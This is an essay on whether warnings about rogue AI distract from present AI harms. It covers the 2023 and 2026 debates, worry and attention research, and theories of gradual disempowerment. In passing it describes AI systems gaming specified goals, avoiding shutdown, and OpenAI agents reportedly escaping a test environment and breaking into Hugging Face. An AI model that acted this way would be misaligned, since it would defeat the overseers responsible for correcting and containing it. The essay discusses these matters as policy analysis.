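# Does Fear of Rogue Machines Crowd Out Attention to Other AI Failures?

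## The claim that fear of rogue machines hides other AI failures

Public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) often returns to rogue-machine scenarios, which are stories or forecasts in which an AI system acts against people on its own initiative, whether or not it is conscious. The gravest involve existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2023, a mixed group of academics, journalists and technology executives has objected to how much attention these scenarios get. Their claim, the distraction hypothesis, is that talk of extinction by AI crowds out attention to harm that AI causes now, such as biased decisions, fraud, lost jobs and unsafe advice. Crowding out means that concern, coverage, lawmaking or funding for one problem falls because people are attending to another.

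### Two versions of the rogue machine

The familiar rogue machine comes from films like the *Terminator* series, in which a military computer network becomes conscious, decides that people are its enemy and tries to exterminate them. Audiences grasp the danger at once because the machine has a motive that a human villain might have.

Huw Price, a philosopher who helped to run a Cambridge centre on existential risk, describes the main concern of researchers who worry about losing control of AI as the control problem. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he explains that an artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, might find unintended ways of achieving its assigned goals, with disastrous consequences. These researchers reason that engineers can state or reward only an approximation of what they want. A more capable system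 finds more ways to satisfy the approximation, including ways that nobody thought to rule out, and some of those ways hurt people. They can include avoiding being switched off, since a system achieves nothing once it is off. The machine doesn't have to feel anything or wish anyone ill for this to happen.

Three other AI failures are less dramatic than a machine going rogue. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without anyone seizing power. Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the stated target but fails its purpose. For example, a system given the task of shortening a hospital's waiting list might strike patients off it. Researchers call this reward hacking when it arises from a training reward. Over-reliance is trusting an AI system more than its reliability warrants, which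 both individuals and institutions can do.

These failures do not divide neatly between the two sides of the debate. The control problem, as Price describes it, is specification gaming by a very capable machine, so a researcher who works on one is partly working on the other. Gradual disempowerment lies mostly in the future, and if it became permanent it would be an existential catastrophe without a rogue machine. Over-reliance fits most easily among present harms. Evidence about whether extinction talk hides "present harms" therefore does not necessarily apply to all three.

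### The distraction hypothesis in 2023

The complaint took shape in the spring of 2023. In March an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied on 15 May that it was important to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

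In June the journal *Nature* made this complaint in an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI Now Institute, a New York organisation that studies the social consequences of AI, reproduced the editors' two main reasons on its website. The first was that the prospect of an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete for it, which helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. The second was that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation while other communities go unheard. Amba Kak, the institute's director, told the journal that letters from industry leaders were drawing "boundaries around who counts as an expert". Both reasons concern who profits from the fear and who gets to speak. The editors also charged that attention had moved away from present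 harms, and they supported this with the image of a magician's sleight of hand.

The next month, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues explained how fear of rogue AI could draw attention away from other problems. They argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. Public attention is also limited, and it tends to concentrate on the same issues because people take cues from one another. The researchers compared extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, a real danger on which governments spend little because it is unlikely and other problems are more pressing. They added that rules designed for one risk might damage work on another. Limits on the open release of AI models make sense if the aim is to stop an autonomous system from escaping human control, but they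 could hamper efforts to make AI transparent or to prevent monopolies.

Richards and colleagues objected to ranking research on extinction among the world's highest priorities, though they did not want the research to stop. They also conceded that talk of a rogue superintelligence draws policymakers and the public to AI safety. If that effect is stronger than any distraction, talk of extinction raises concern about other AI problems, and the hypothesis fails. They also argued that a hostile AI would need people until mining, shipping, power generation and chipmaking all ran without human labour, and that each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene. This will not reassure anyone who fears gradual disempowerment, because those steps are the process they fear.

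Executives at two of the largest technology firms asked for less doomsday talk, although *Nature*'s editors had argued that such talk works to the advantage of technology firms. Nick Clegg of Meta, the owner of Facebook, spoke to BBC radio on 1 November 2023, as governments met at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety. He called the summit worthwhile but did not want "proximate challenges" to be "crowded out by a lot of speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions", as The New Daily (2023) reported. He also wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself, which would clearly suit a company that builds it. The other executive, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the four researchers above, was a vice president at Google.

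Price and Connelly (2023) responded to *Nature* in July with *Nature and the Machines*, and Price then developed the argument in a second reply of his own. He argues that the more disastrous a potential failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He calls this principle "big bang, low bar". Taking an empty threat seriously wastes effort, whereas dismissing a real one could kill eight billion people. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to set the risk aside, much as it falls on the prosecution in a criminal trial, where convicting the innocent is the worse mistake.

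Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold on the booster seals. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers thought the true figure was nearer 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a guide, though he treats even that as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk. He adds that *Nature*'s editors had no body of expertise to justify dismissing the danger so confidently.

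The obvious objection is that any imagined disaster, if large enough, would then justify any precaution. Richards and colleagues made a version of this objection when they compared the case for worrying about rogue AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs every earthly concern, however improbable the loss. Price answers this kind of objection by saying that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Richards and colleagues thought extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. Much of the dispute is about that probability, on which the field's leading scientists disagree.

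Price says little about displacement. He grants that time and money are finite, then asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk, since regulators must deal with both and decisions made now will constrain later ones. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), published in *Time* that August, took the same position. But the principle that people should care about both does not show that crowding out never happens. It could even justify some crowding out, because if the distant risk is large enough, moving money towards it may be right even though work on present harms suffers. The 2023 exchange was mostly about whether extinction deserved the attention, and it left open whether other issues had suffered as a result.

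### The surge of 2026

The chief executives of the major AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. In July 2026, employees of those companies published a longer warning, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shortly after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The employees wrote that AI capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools the world would need to deliberately pace automated AI development, but they did not call for a pause. An early version carried 1,171 names, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Beatrice Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across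 Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) gave a higher figure a day after publication, and by 2 August the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted 1,324.

The wider public took notice six weeks later, on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. Nick Lichtenberg reported in *Fortune* that the thread passed 100 million views within days (*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). Jan Leike's very similar post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views, and a warning from Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had drawn about one million in two days.

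A second count is similar, though it comes from a personal blog and not a newsroom. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) put Coxon's total at 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times Leike's, which implies about six million for Leike. View counts are a rough guide because they measure how often a platform displayed a post, which is weak evidence of how many people read or believed it.

Coxon's colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on legislation to pause AI development. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*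 (Berkowitz, 2026) and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* both reported his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

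By then the film villain and the researchers' argument had become mixed. Coxon objected to companies racing to build systems that improve themselves, and he said in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'".

It is unclear why this warning spread when earlier ones had not. More senior people had already made the same argument, so Lichtenberg looks for causes other than the argument itself. One is the backlash against data centres, the large computing sites that run AI. American opinion had turned against them in February and March 2026, and Coxon's audience was ready to think badly of the industry. The other is an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which repeated exposure makes a claim seem more plausible, whether or not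 it is true. Lichtenberg tests neither explanation. If the first is right, though, concern about a present harm made people more receptive to fear of extinction, and the two worries reinforced each other, at least at first.

### The critics of September 2026

Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, drew the opposite lesson from the same sequence of events. Writing in *The Intercept* on 14 September, she found it suspicious that the chief executives had issued their warnings just as people across the political spectrum were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms. Whatever the executives' motives, she argued, warnings of extinction give the industry a "highly convenient" excuse for leaving aside the damage its products are already doing. She added that the people who gain from investment in AI are likely to be the same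 people who gain from investment in AI safety, though she noted that AI stocks had recently fallen. Her examples establish that present harms were drawing plenty of public attention until the warnings. For the hypothesis to hold, that attention must have fallen afterwards, which an essay published six days after Coxon's thread could hardly show.

Philip Ball (2026) was more generous about motives in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published the same day in the British magazine *The New World*. He thought Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, and blamed journalists for accepting Hubinger's 10 percent figure without asking how he arrived at it. Among the real dangers, Ball listed fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, breach of copyright and deepfakes that subvert democracy. He argued, following Jack Stilgoe, a science policy scholar at University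 College London, that existential claims may hide such dangers, intentionally or not.

His more original point is about blame. News reports said OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", as though it were a criminal. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. On this view, the rogue-machine story can mislead people about a single event as well as about priorities, because it blames the machine instead of the company that failed to secure it. The story could do this even if it didn't reduce anyone's concern about fraud or deepfakes.

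Ten days later Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), called the extinction debate largely beside the point. He did not dismiss the danger from rogue agents or superintelligence, but complained that people fixated on it were forgetting the harm AI already does. That harm, he argued, comes from flawed technology in too many hands rather than from machines smarter than their makers. Most of his examples involve over-reliance on AI. In the most serious, which he takes from CNN, an American military analyst used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes had taken off for an operation to board it before officials checked the report and cancelled the operation. Marcetic also points to students who hand their assignments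 to AI and learn little, a habit that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology call "cognitive surrender".

Jacobin had already published both sides of this dispute. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that insiders who say their products could end humanity are also saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Leigh Phillips replied a day later in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that the left should not dismiss the dangers as hype. People can therefore be hostile to the AI companies without accepting the distraction hypothesis.

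### Concern, attention and resources

Lennard, Ball and Marcetic each point to both prominent talk of extinction and serious present harm. The two can coexist whether the talk reduces concern about the harm, increases it or has no effect on it. Breaking the hypothesis into three questions helps show which of these is happening.

Hearing about extinction may not make people less concerned about other AI failures. People don't have a fixed amount of worry, and a frightening warning may make them more anxious about AI in general. Researchers can test this directly by giving a warning to some people and not to others, then comparing what the two groups worry about.

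Newsrooms and legislatures have limited room for any topic, since a front page holds only a few stories and a parliament sits for only so many days. A story about rogue machines could therefore displace one about another AI failure, but it might instead displace one about taxes or football and leave coverage of biased algorithms unchanged.

Fear of rogue machines could draw money and researchers' time away from other AI failures. A foundation with a fixed budget that funds one project has less left for others. But the fear can also attract donors who would never have paid for work on bias or over-reliance, and then research on rogue machines grows without shrinking research on those problems.

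The answers may differ by question and by failure. In each case, the right comparison is with what would have happened without the extinction warnings. For instance, news coverage of AI fraud could rise every month and still be lower than it would have been without those warnings.

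## How one worry might displace another

One worry can crowd out another only if they compete for something limited. Some psychologists think people have a limited capacity for worry, while scholars of the news think the limit is on attention. According to a rival theory, worrying about one thing makes people worry more about others.

### A limited supply of worry

Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer coined the term "finite pool of worry" in 1991, according to the Association for Psychological Science. They proposed that as people worry more about one risk, they worry less about others. Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies decisions, applied this idea to climate change, warning that vivid images of a warmer world might raise concern about the climate and lower concern about other dangers (Weber, 2006).

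Her main evidence came from an experiment with Argentine farmers, which Hansen and colleagues reported in 2004. The farmers planned a season's crops and rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the weather, the cost of supplies and the price of crops. They then made the same decisions in a second scenario, which added a forecast of a bad La Niña season. Their worry about the climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing about Argentine politics had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47 on a scale where −1 is a perfect trade-off. These correlations are weaker evidence than the fall in political worry, since farmers in different circumstances may fear different things.

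Weber also described a "single action bias", in which people worried about a risk tend to take one precaution and then stop, probably because the first step relieves their worry. Radiologists who find one abnormality on an X-ray often stop looking and miss others. Argentine farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or to buy crop insurance. In AI policy, a well-publicised law against catastrophic risk might calm voters about AI in general and reduce the pressure for rules on biased decisions. Concern about catastrophe would then crowd out attention to other AI failures even if people could worry about any number of things at once.

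### Limited room in the news and in politics

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues the public and politicians think are important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw ran the first well-known test of the idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, and compared the answers with how prominent the same issues were in the news. The two rankings matched closely. An issue can move up in a ranking only if another moves down.

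Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, turned that unstated assumption into a theory. He concluded that an issue can rise on the public agenda only at the expense of others. An American network's evening newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of *The New York Times* usually held seven or eight. Even when pollsters set no limit, the average person could name no more than four or five important issues. Legislators have to settle priorities among themselves, and Zhu took the budget as the best measure of those priorities.

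His model follows the share of the public that names an issue as the country's most important problem. With two issues, it reads:

change in *P* = *b* × *M* × *Q* − *c* × *N* × *P*

Here *P* is the share of people who name the issue, and *M* is the number of recent news stories about it. *Q* and *N* are the same quantities for the rival issue, and *b* and *c* measure how strongly coverage sways people. The first product represents people who switch from the rival issue because of this issue's coverage, and the second represents people who switch to the rival because of its coverage.

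Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession, using 48 weeks of news and 16 opinion polls from June 1990 to April 1991. Public concern did shift between the deficit and the conflict. It moved toward the deficit around the government shutdown of October 1990, and toward the conflict after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as American forces gathered. But coverage of either one increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters kept speculating about the damage to the economy.

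Zhu counted four of his six results in favour of the theory, but two of those were not statistically significant. That leaves two clear cases of competition and two of the reverse. He also had to estimate opinion in the weeks between polls. The study is still useful for AI because it suggests that a story about one problem can raise concern about another when reporters connect them. A report on an escaped AI agent might raise concern about over-reliance if it explains that the company's staff had trusted their safeguards too much.

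### How an alarm grows and fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs used ecology to illustrate his issue-attention cycle, a five-stage account of how public attention to a problem changes over time. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists the stages as the pre-problem state, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", a growing awareness of what progress would cost, a gradual loss of interest and a post-problem state. It also looked for the cycle in the record of American government and found that agencies reorganised most actively when public concern was at its peak or just afterwards. A problem that gets little attention at that time may be left out of the new arrangements, which can last long after the alarm has died down.

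Downs's cycle does not explain why a particular problem causes alarm. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the mental shortcut of judging how likely an event is by how easily an example comes to mind. In its account, a cascade usually begins with a striking event, and the belief then spreads in two ways. People who know little about the subject adopt what others seem to believe, and people who have doubts keep quiet or go along to gain approval. Both responses make the claim circulate more, so more examples come to mind and the claim seems even more plausible.

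Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, companies or officials who try to start a cascade for their own ends, selfish or not. Critics who think technology executives talk up extinction for profit are accusing them of this, but campaigners against deepfakes or data centres can use the same methods. Cascades can overcome public apathy about a neglected problem as well as produce bad laws, and they crowd out other concerns only if attention or money is limited. The theory gives a reason to expect that limited attention and money will go to risks with memorable examples, however large or small those risks are.

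### Whether COVID-19 displaced worry about the climate

Researchers could use the pandemic as a natural test of the finite pool of worry, because a frightening new danger arrived within weeks while the danger from climate change stayed about the same.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, questioned the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, their views of how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. In June 2020, after three months of lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose COVID-19. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064%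 between March and August 2020, so people were talking about the climate less even though they thought it about as serious as before.

Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, compared the answers of 7,998 members of a Norwegian national panel in January 2020 and January 2021. Worry about climate change showed a small but significant fall, as the theory predicts. If fear of the virus had caused it, the fall should have been largest among the people who feared infection most. A subsample of 2,065 showed no such link, and people who worried more about infection were, if anything, slightly more worried about the climate. Respondents born in 1980 or later showed no significant fall, although they feared the virus about as much as most older people did. However, fear of infection was fairly low in Norway, so it may have been too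 weak to displace much.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They concluded that attention may be finite, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Weber was one of the seven researchers. An early version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but attention to unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic was affecting, rose too. Zhu had found the same pattern with the recession thirty years earlier.

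Some evidence supports the older theory. Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) quotes a study of Twitter from 2019 to 2021 in which tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anger as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. That could mean people had less worry to spare, or only that the angriest users had moved to another subject. *Credible Threat*, an American survey experiment, found that people tended to support policies against whichever threat they had just been considering, the virus or climate change. Gregersen and colleagues say its researchers took this as a sign of a finite pool, though supporting a policy is not the same as worrying. Even without a limit on emotion, people may calmly decide that a slow danger can wait during an emergency, an explanation that *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls rational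 prioritization.

On balance, the pandemic studies make it unlikely that a new fear generally reduces worry about an old one. They give stronger evidence for a limit on attention than for a limit on worry. But COVID-19 and climate change have less in common than two problems with AI do, so concern may shift more easily between extinction and over-reliance on AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments about AI itself and found no drop in concern about immediate harms.

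### When two concerns help each other

The blogger Scott Alexander and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes both argue that the distraction hypothesis makes little sense if taken literally. Byrnes, who is very worried about extinction by AI, asks why nobody complains that talk of police incompetence distracts from police corruption. Headlines and legislators' time are limited for policing too, but if stories about incompetent police attract readers, editors are likely to want more stories about corrupt police as well, and to make room by cutting articles on other subjects, such as property prices or a new drug.

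Byrnes then argues that the complaint sounds natural about AI because of rivalry between groups. The people who campaign against police incompetence mostly campaign against corruption too, so a success for one cause raises the standing of both. By contrast, Americans who want to send troops against drug cartels and those who want to fund addiction clinics are usually political opponents. When one side succeeds, the other loses influence, so either can sensibly call the other's cause a distraction. Byrnes suspects that many critics of extinction talk see its advocates as rivals of this kind. If he is right, the two groups are competing for seats on advisory panels and appearances on the news. *Nature*'s editors made a similar complaint in 2023 about whose voices went unheard.

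Readers of Byrnes's argument raised two objections. One was that his comparison assumes both problems are real. To someone who finds extinction by AI absurd, the better comparison is a police reformer whom interviewers keep asking about officers possessed by demons. That reformer has good reason to call the topic a distraction, at least in the interview. The other objection was that newspapers assign reporters to subjects, so a technology reporter who spends a week on rogue machines is not spending it on biased algorithms. Byrnes replied that newspapers move staff to a big story, as they did when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

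Stories within one subject can still compete for attention. After the *Sewol* ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, media attention to the ferry's owner displaced attention to the government, the other main target of blame. Philip Ball's complaint about reports of a "rogue" OpenAI model concerns this kind of competition. Scrutiny of the company could shrink even while coverage of AI grew overall.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

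In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rewrote the distraction hypothesis as a formal argument to check each part. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies keep public discussion on future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. The second premise is that these effects, if real, distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

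Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase, and thought the release of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. They agreed that executives are prominent in policy debates, but pointed out that tobacco and energy executives were prominent too, and usually played risks down. Power and resources would explain the executives' influence without any talk of extinction.

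Researchers found little sign that companies steer discussion of AI towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Google took the feature offline and its chief executive called the results unacceptable. That same year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

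Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the second premise, because attention and resources are not always zero-sum. They allow for some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about present harms may prioritize cleaning bias and toxic language out of training data, which may be nearly useless to someone worried about extinction. Overall, they judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported".

That verdict is reasonable given the evidence they had, but critics could still challenge it. They show that attention to present harms held steady or grew, but it might have grown more without the concern about existential risk. Crowding out could also happen without any of their four effects if editors ran out of space. They treat existential risk as extinction, so their analysis leaves out gradual disempowerment. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the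 2023 letter calling for a pause.

Swoboda and colleagues' third answer is also out of date. They predicted that putting future catastrophe at the centre of public discussion would be a risky strategy for a company, since it would probably bring more regulation. In September 2026 several chief executives did this, and within days a senator was drafting a bill to pause AI development.

### Neglect without crowding out

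A problem can lack attention even when no other problem has drawn it away. Simonpoli (2023), a student writing for a London School of Economics blog, lists three features that Downs thought made a social problem likely to fade from view: most people do not suffer from it, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting enough to hold an audience.

Over-reliance on AI fits this description well. The harm is spread thinly over many people, such as a student who learns a little less or an official who passes on a wrong summary. It is hard to count because nobody files a report when a tired doctor accepts a poor suggestion and the patient gets better anyway. Over-reliance can also be profitable for a firm that has replaced careful checking with a cheap machine, so the people best placed to notice the problem have a reason not to look for it.

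Gradual disempowerment is also less likely to cause alarm because it is slow. Weber explains that people picture distant events in abstract terms, which stir little feeling. Studies of how people judge hazards find that fear depends heavily on dread, which is strongest when a danger seems catastrophic and beyond the person's control. A hostile superintelligence is an extreme example of such a danger. A slow change seems manageable. For example, people who expect the climate to warm gradually suppose they can always move somewhere cooler.

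Journalists may neglect a problem such as over-reliance on AI because warnings about rogue machines crowd it out, or because it was always too dull or too profitable to discuss. Timing helps to separate these explanations. If journalists ignored over-reliance before rogue machines became news, and still ignore it whenever that news dies down, then rogue machines are not the reason. Fewer warnings about extinction would bring the problem more attention only if such warnings had been crowding it out.

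### Falling share and falling volume

Suppose that newspapers print 40 stories a month about rogue machines and 10 about over-reliance, and that after a dramatic warning the figures rise to 160 and 15. Over-reliance's share of the combined coverage falls by more than half, from 20% (10 of 50 stories) to just under 9% (15 of 175), even though the number of stories about it grows by half. A critic of the warning could accurately cite the fall in share, and a defender the rise in coverage.

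Neither number shows whether crowding out occurred, because that depends on how many stories about over-reliance the papers would have printed without the warning. If they would have printed 25, because AI was spreading through offices and schools anyway, the warning reduced coverage of the topic by 10 stories. If they would have printed only 10, the warning increased it by five.

A topic's share also depends on the total it is measured against. If the papers print 1,000 stories a month on all subjects, over-reliance has gone from 1% of the news to 1.5%. The two AI topics together have gained 125 stories, so other subjects have lost 125. Zhu's zero-sum theory would be right about the newspaper as a whole, but the distraction hypothesis could still be wrong about AI. The fall in climate's share of British tweets is similarly ambiguous, because people in lockdown may have been tweeting more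 overall.

### What each theory predicts

The theories make different predictions about what happens when warnings about rogue machines suddenly increase. Some entries below extend a theory beyond what its creators tested, especially for laws and budgets.

| Theory | Surveys | News | Laws | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite pool of worry | Worry about other AI failures falls | Audiences lose interest in other AI failures | Public pressure for rules on present harms weakens | Donors and voters care less about paying for other work |
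| Zero-sum agenda-setting | Fewer people name some other issue as most important | Some other subject loses space, which may or may not be an AI subject | Some other bill waits | Some other item shrinks unless the total grows |
| Issue-attention cycle | Concern about rogue machines rises, then fades | Coverage rises and fades too | Governments act near the peak | New money arrives near the peak |
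| Availability cascade | People judge the most repeated danger to be the most likely | Stories resemble the event that began the alarm | Rules address the memorable case | Money follows memorable examples more than the size of a risk |
| Complementary concerns | Worry about several AI failures rises together | Stories about several AI failures increase | Broad AI bills gain support | New donors enlarge the total |
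| Independent neglect | Worry about quiet failures barely moves | Quiet failures get little coverage before, during and after | Few bills address them at any time | Little money goes to them at any time |

The wording of a survey can determine which theory seems correct. When a poll asks for the single most important problem, one concern's share can rise only if another's falls, so the results will tend to show competition even among people who have become more worried about everything. Asking people to rate each danger separately avoids this problem because all the ratings can rise together.

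## Three kinds of AI failure that have no villain

Gradual disempowerment, specification gaming and over-reliance can each do serious damage without any person or machine intending harm. Gradual disempowerment is mostly a theory about the future, but AI companies have published accounts of specification gaming in their own systems, and hospitals and courts have records of people relying too much on machines.

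### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and his co-authors set out the theory of gradual disempowerment in 2025 as an alternative to scenarios in which AI systems suddenly seize control. Their premise is that institutions serve people partly because those institutions depend on them. A government funded by taxes on wages needs a population healthy and educated enough to work. An army needs soldiers who will obey, and a company needs staff who turn up. Because people can strike, resign, emigrate or vote a government out, whoever is in charge has to give them some of what they want. Once AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, refusing to work is no longer much of a threat.

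*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the theory's predictions for the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, AI takes over people's jobs and then the decisions about what to produce. In culture, large amounts of AI-generated material change which ideas spread, and some of it may exploit people's psychological weaknesses. The state becomes an efficient, AI-managed bureaucracy with few ways for citizens to take part.

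Losses in one area can speed up losses in the others. Suppose a government raises most of its revenue from a few AI companies. It then has more to fear from a company threatening to move abroad than from angry workers, so it drops a rule requiring human managers to approve large decisions. Companies automate more, and the share of the government's revenue that comes from AI rises further. Meanwhile, people get their news and entertainment from AI systems and come to see it as normal for machines to make decisions, so few of them vote to stop the change.

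Every step can make sense to the person who takes it. A minister who lets an AI system draft a bill may get a better bill, and a hospital that automates billing saves money. Kulveit and his co-authors conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough, because institutions as a whole could still drift away from human interests. They think this drift could be permanent and could even end in human extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to live well and a machine-run economy might use those resources for something else. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

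People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority, so delegation alone is not a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases in which people lose their influence over civilisation's direction and permanently lose every realistic means of restoring it, even if they remain numerous and rich. A country that lets AI run its tax office does not meet this definition as long as parliament can take the job back and somebody still knows how to do it.

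No society has ever been able to do without most of its people's labour, so the theory has no direct test. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied a smaller problem in real conversations with chatbots, which it calls situational disempowerment. This happens when relying on a chatbot gives someone a distorted picture of reality, or leads them to judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values. Deference alone does not count, since someone who follows a chatbot's sound advice about a tax form may well gain control over their life. The paper describes Kulveit's scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything in a single conversation. It also predicts that people will face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before competition from autonomous agents. Bad conversations with chatbots show one way people might give up their own judgement, but they can't show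 that institutions will stop needing people.

### Sudden and accumulated catastrophe

Most writing about existential risk from AI describes a single catastrophic event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this to climate change, where individually trivial emissions may add up to irreversible damage.

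The argument depends on how closely modern systems are connected. A disturbance might start as a fault in one AI model, spread to other systems that use the model's output, and grow as each of them builds on the error. Once the network is fragile enough, another small disturbance can tip it into a different state, much as the failure of one power station can bring down a grid.

Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI-generated fakes have made reasoned public debate almost impossible. Governments watch everyone, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. This world has many human villains, but none of them causes the collapse alone. Kulveit's scenario may involve no collapse, and shops could stay full while people's wishes counted for less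 each year.

Kasirzadeh's distinction undermines the division between present harms and existential risk that both sides of the 2023 dispute assumed. If deepfakes, surveillance and lost jobs can add up to a permanent collapse, work on those harms is also work on existential risk, and a foundation that moves money from one to the other may not have abandoned either cause. However, her scenario is a thought experiment that shows how a collapse could happen. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and how to set them.

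Jedlička's main complaint is that feedback in both theories runs only one way, with each loss leading to more losses and society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. In reality people notice what is happening to them, interpret it and organise. He borrows a metaphor from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

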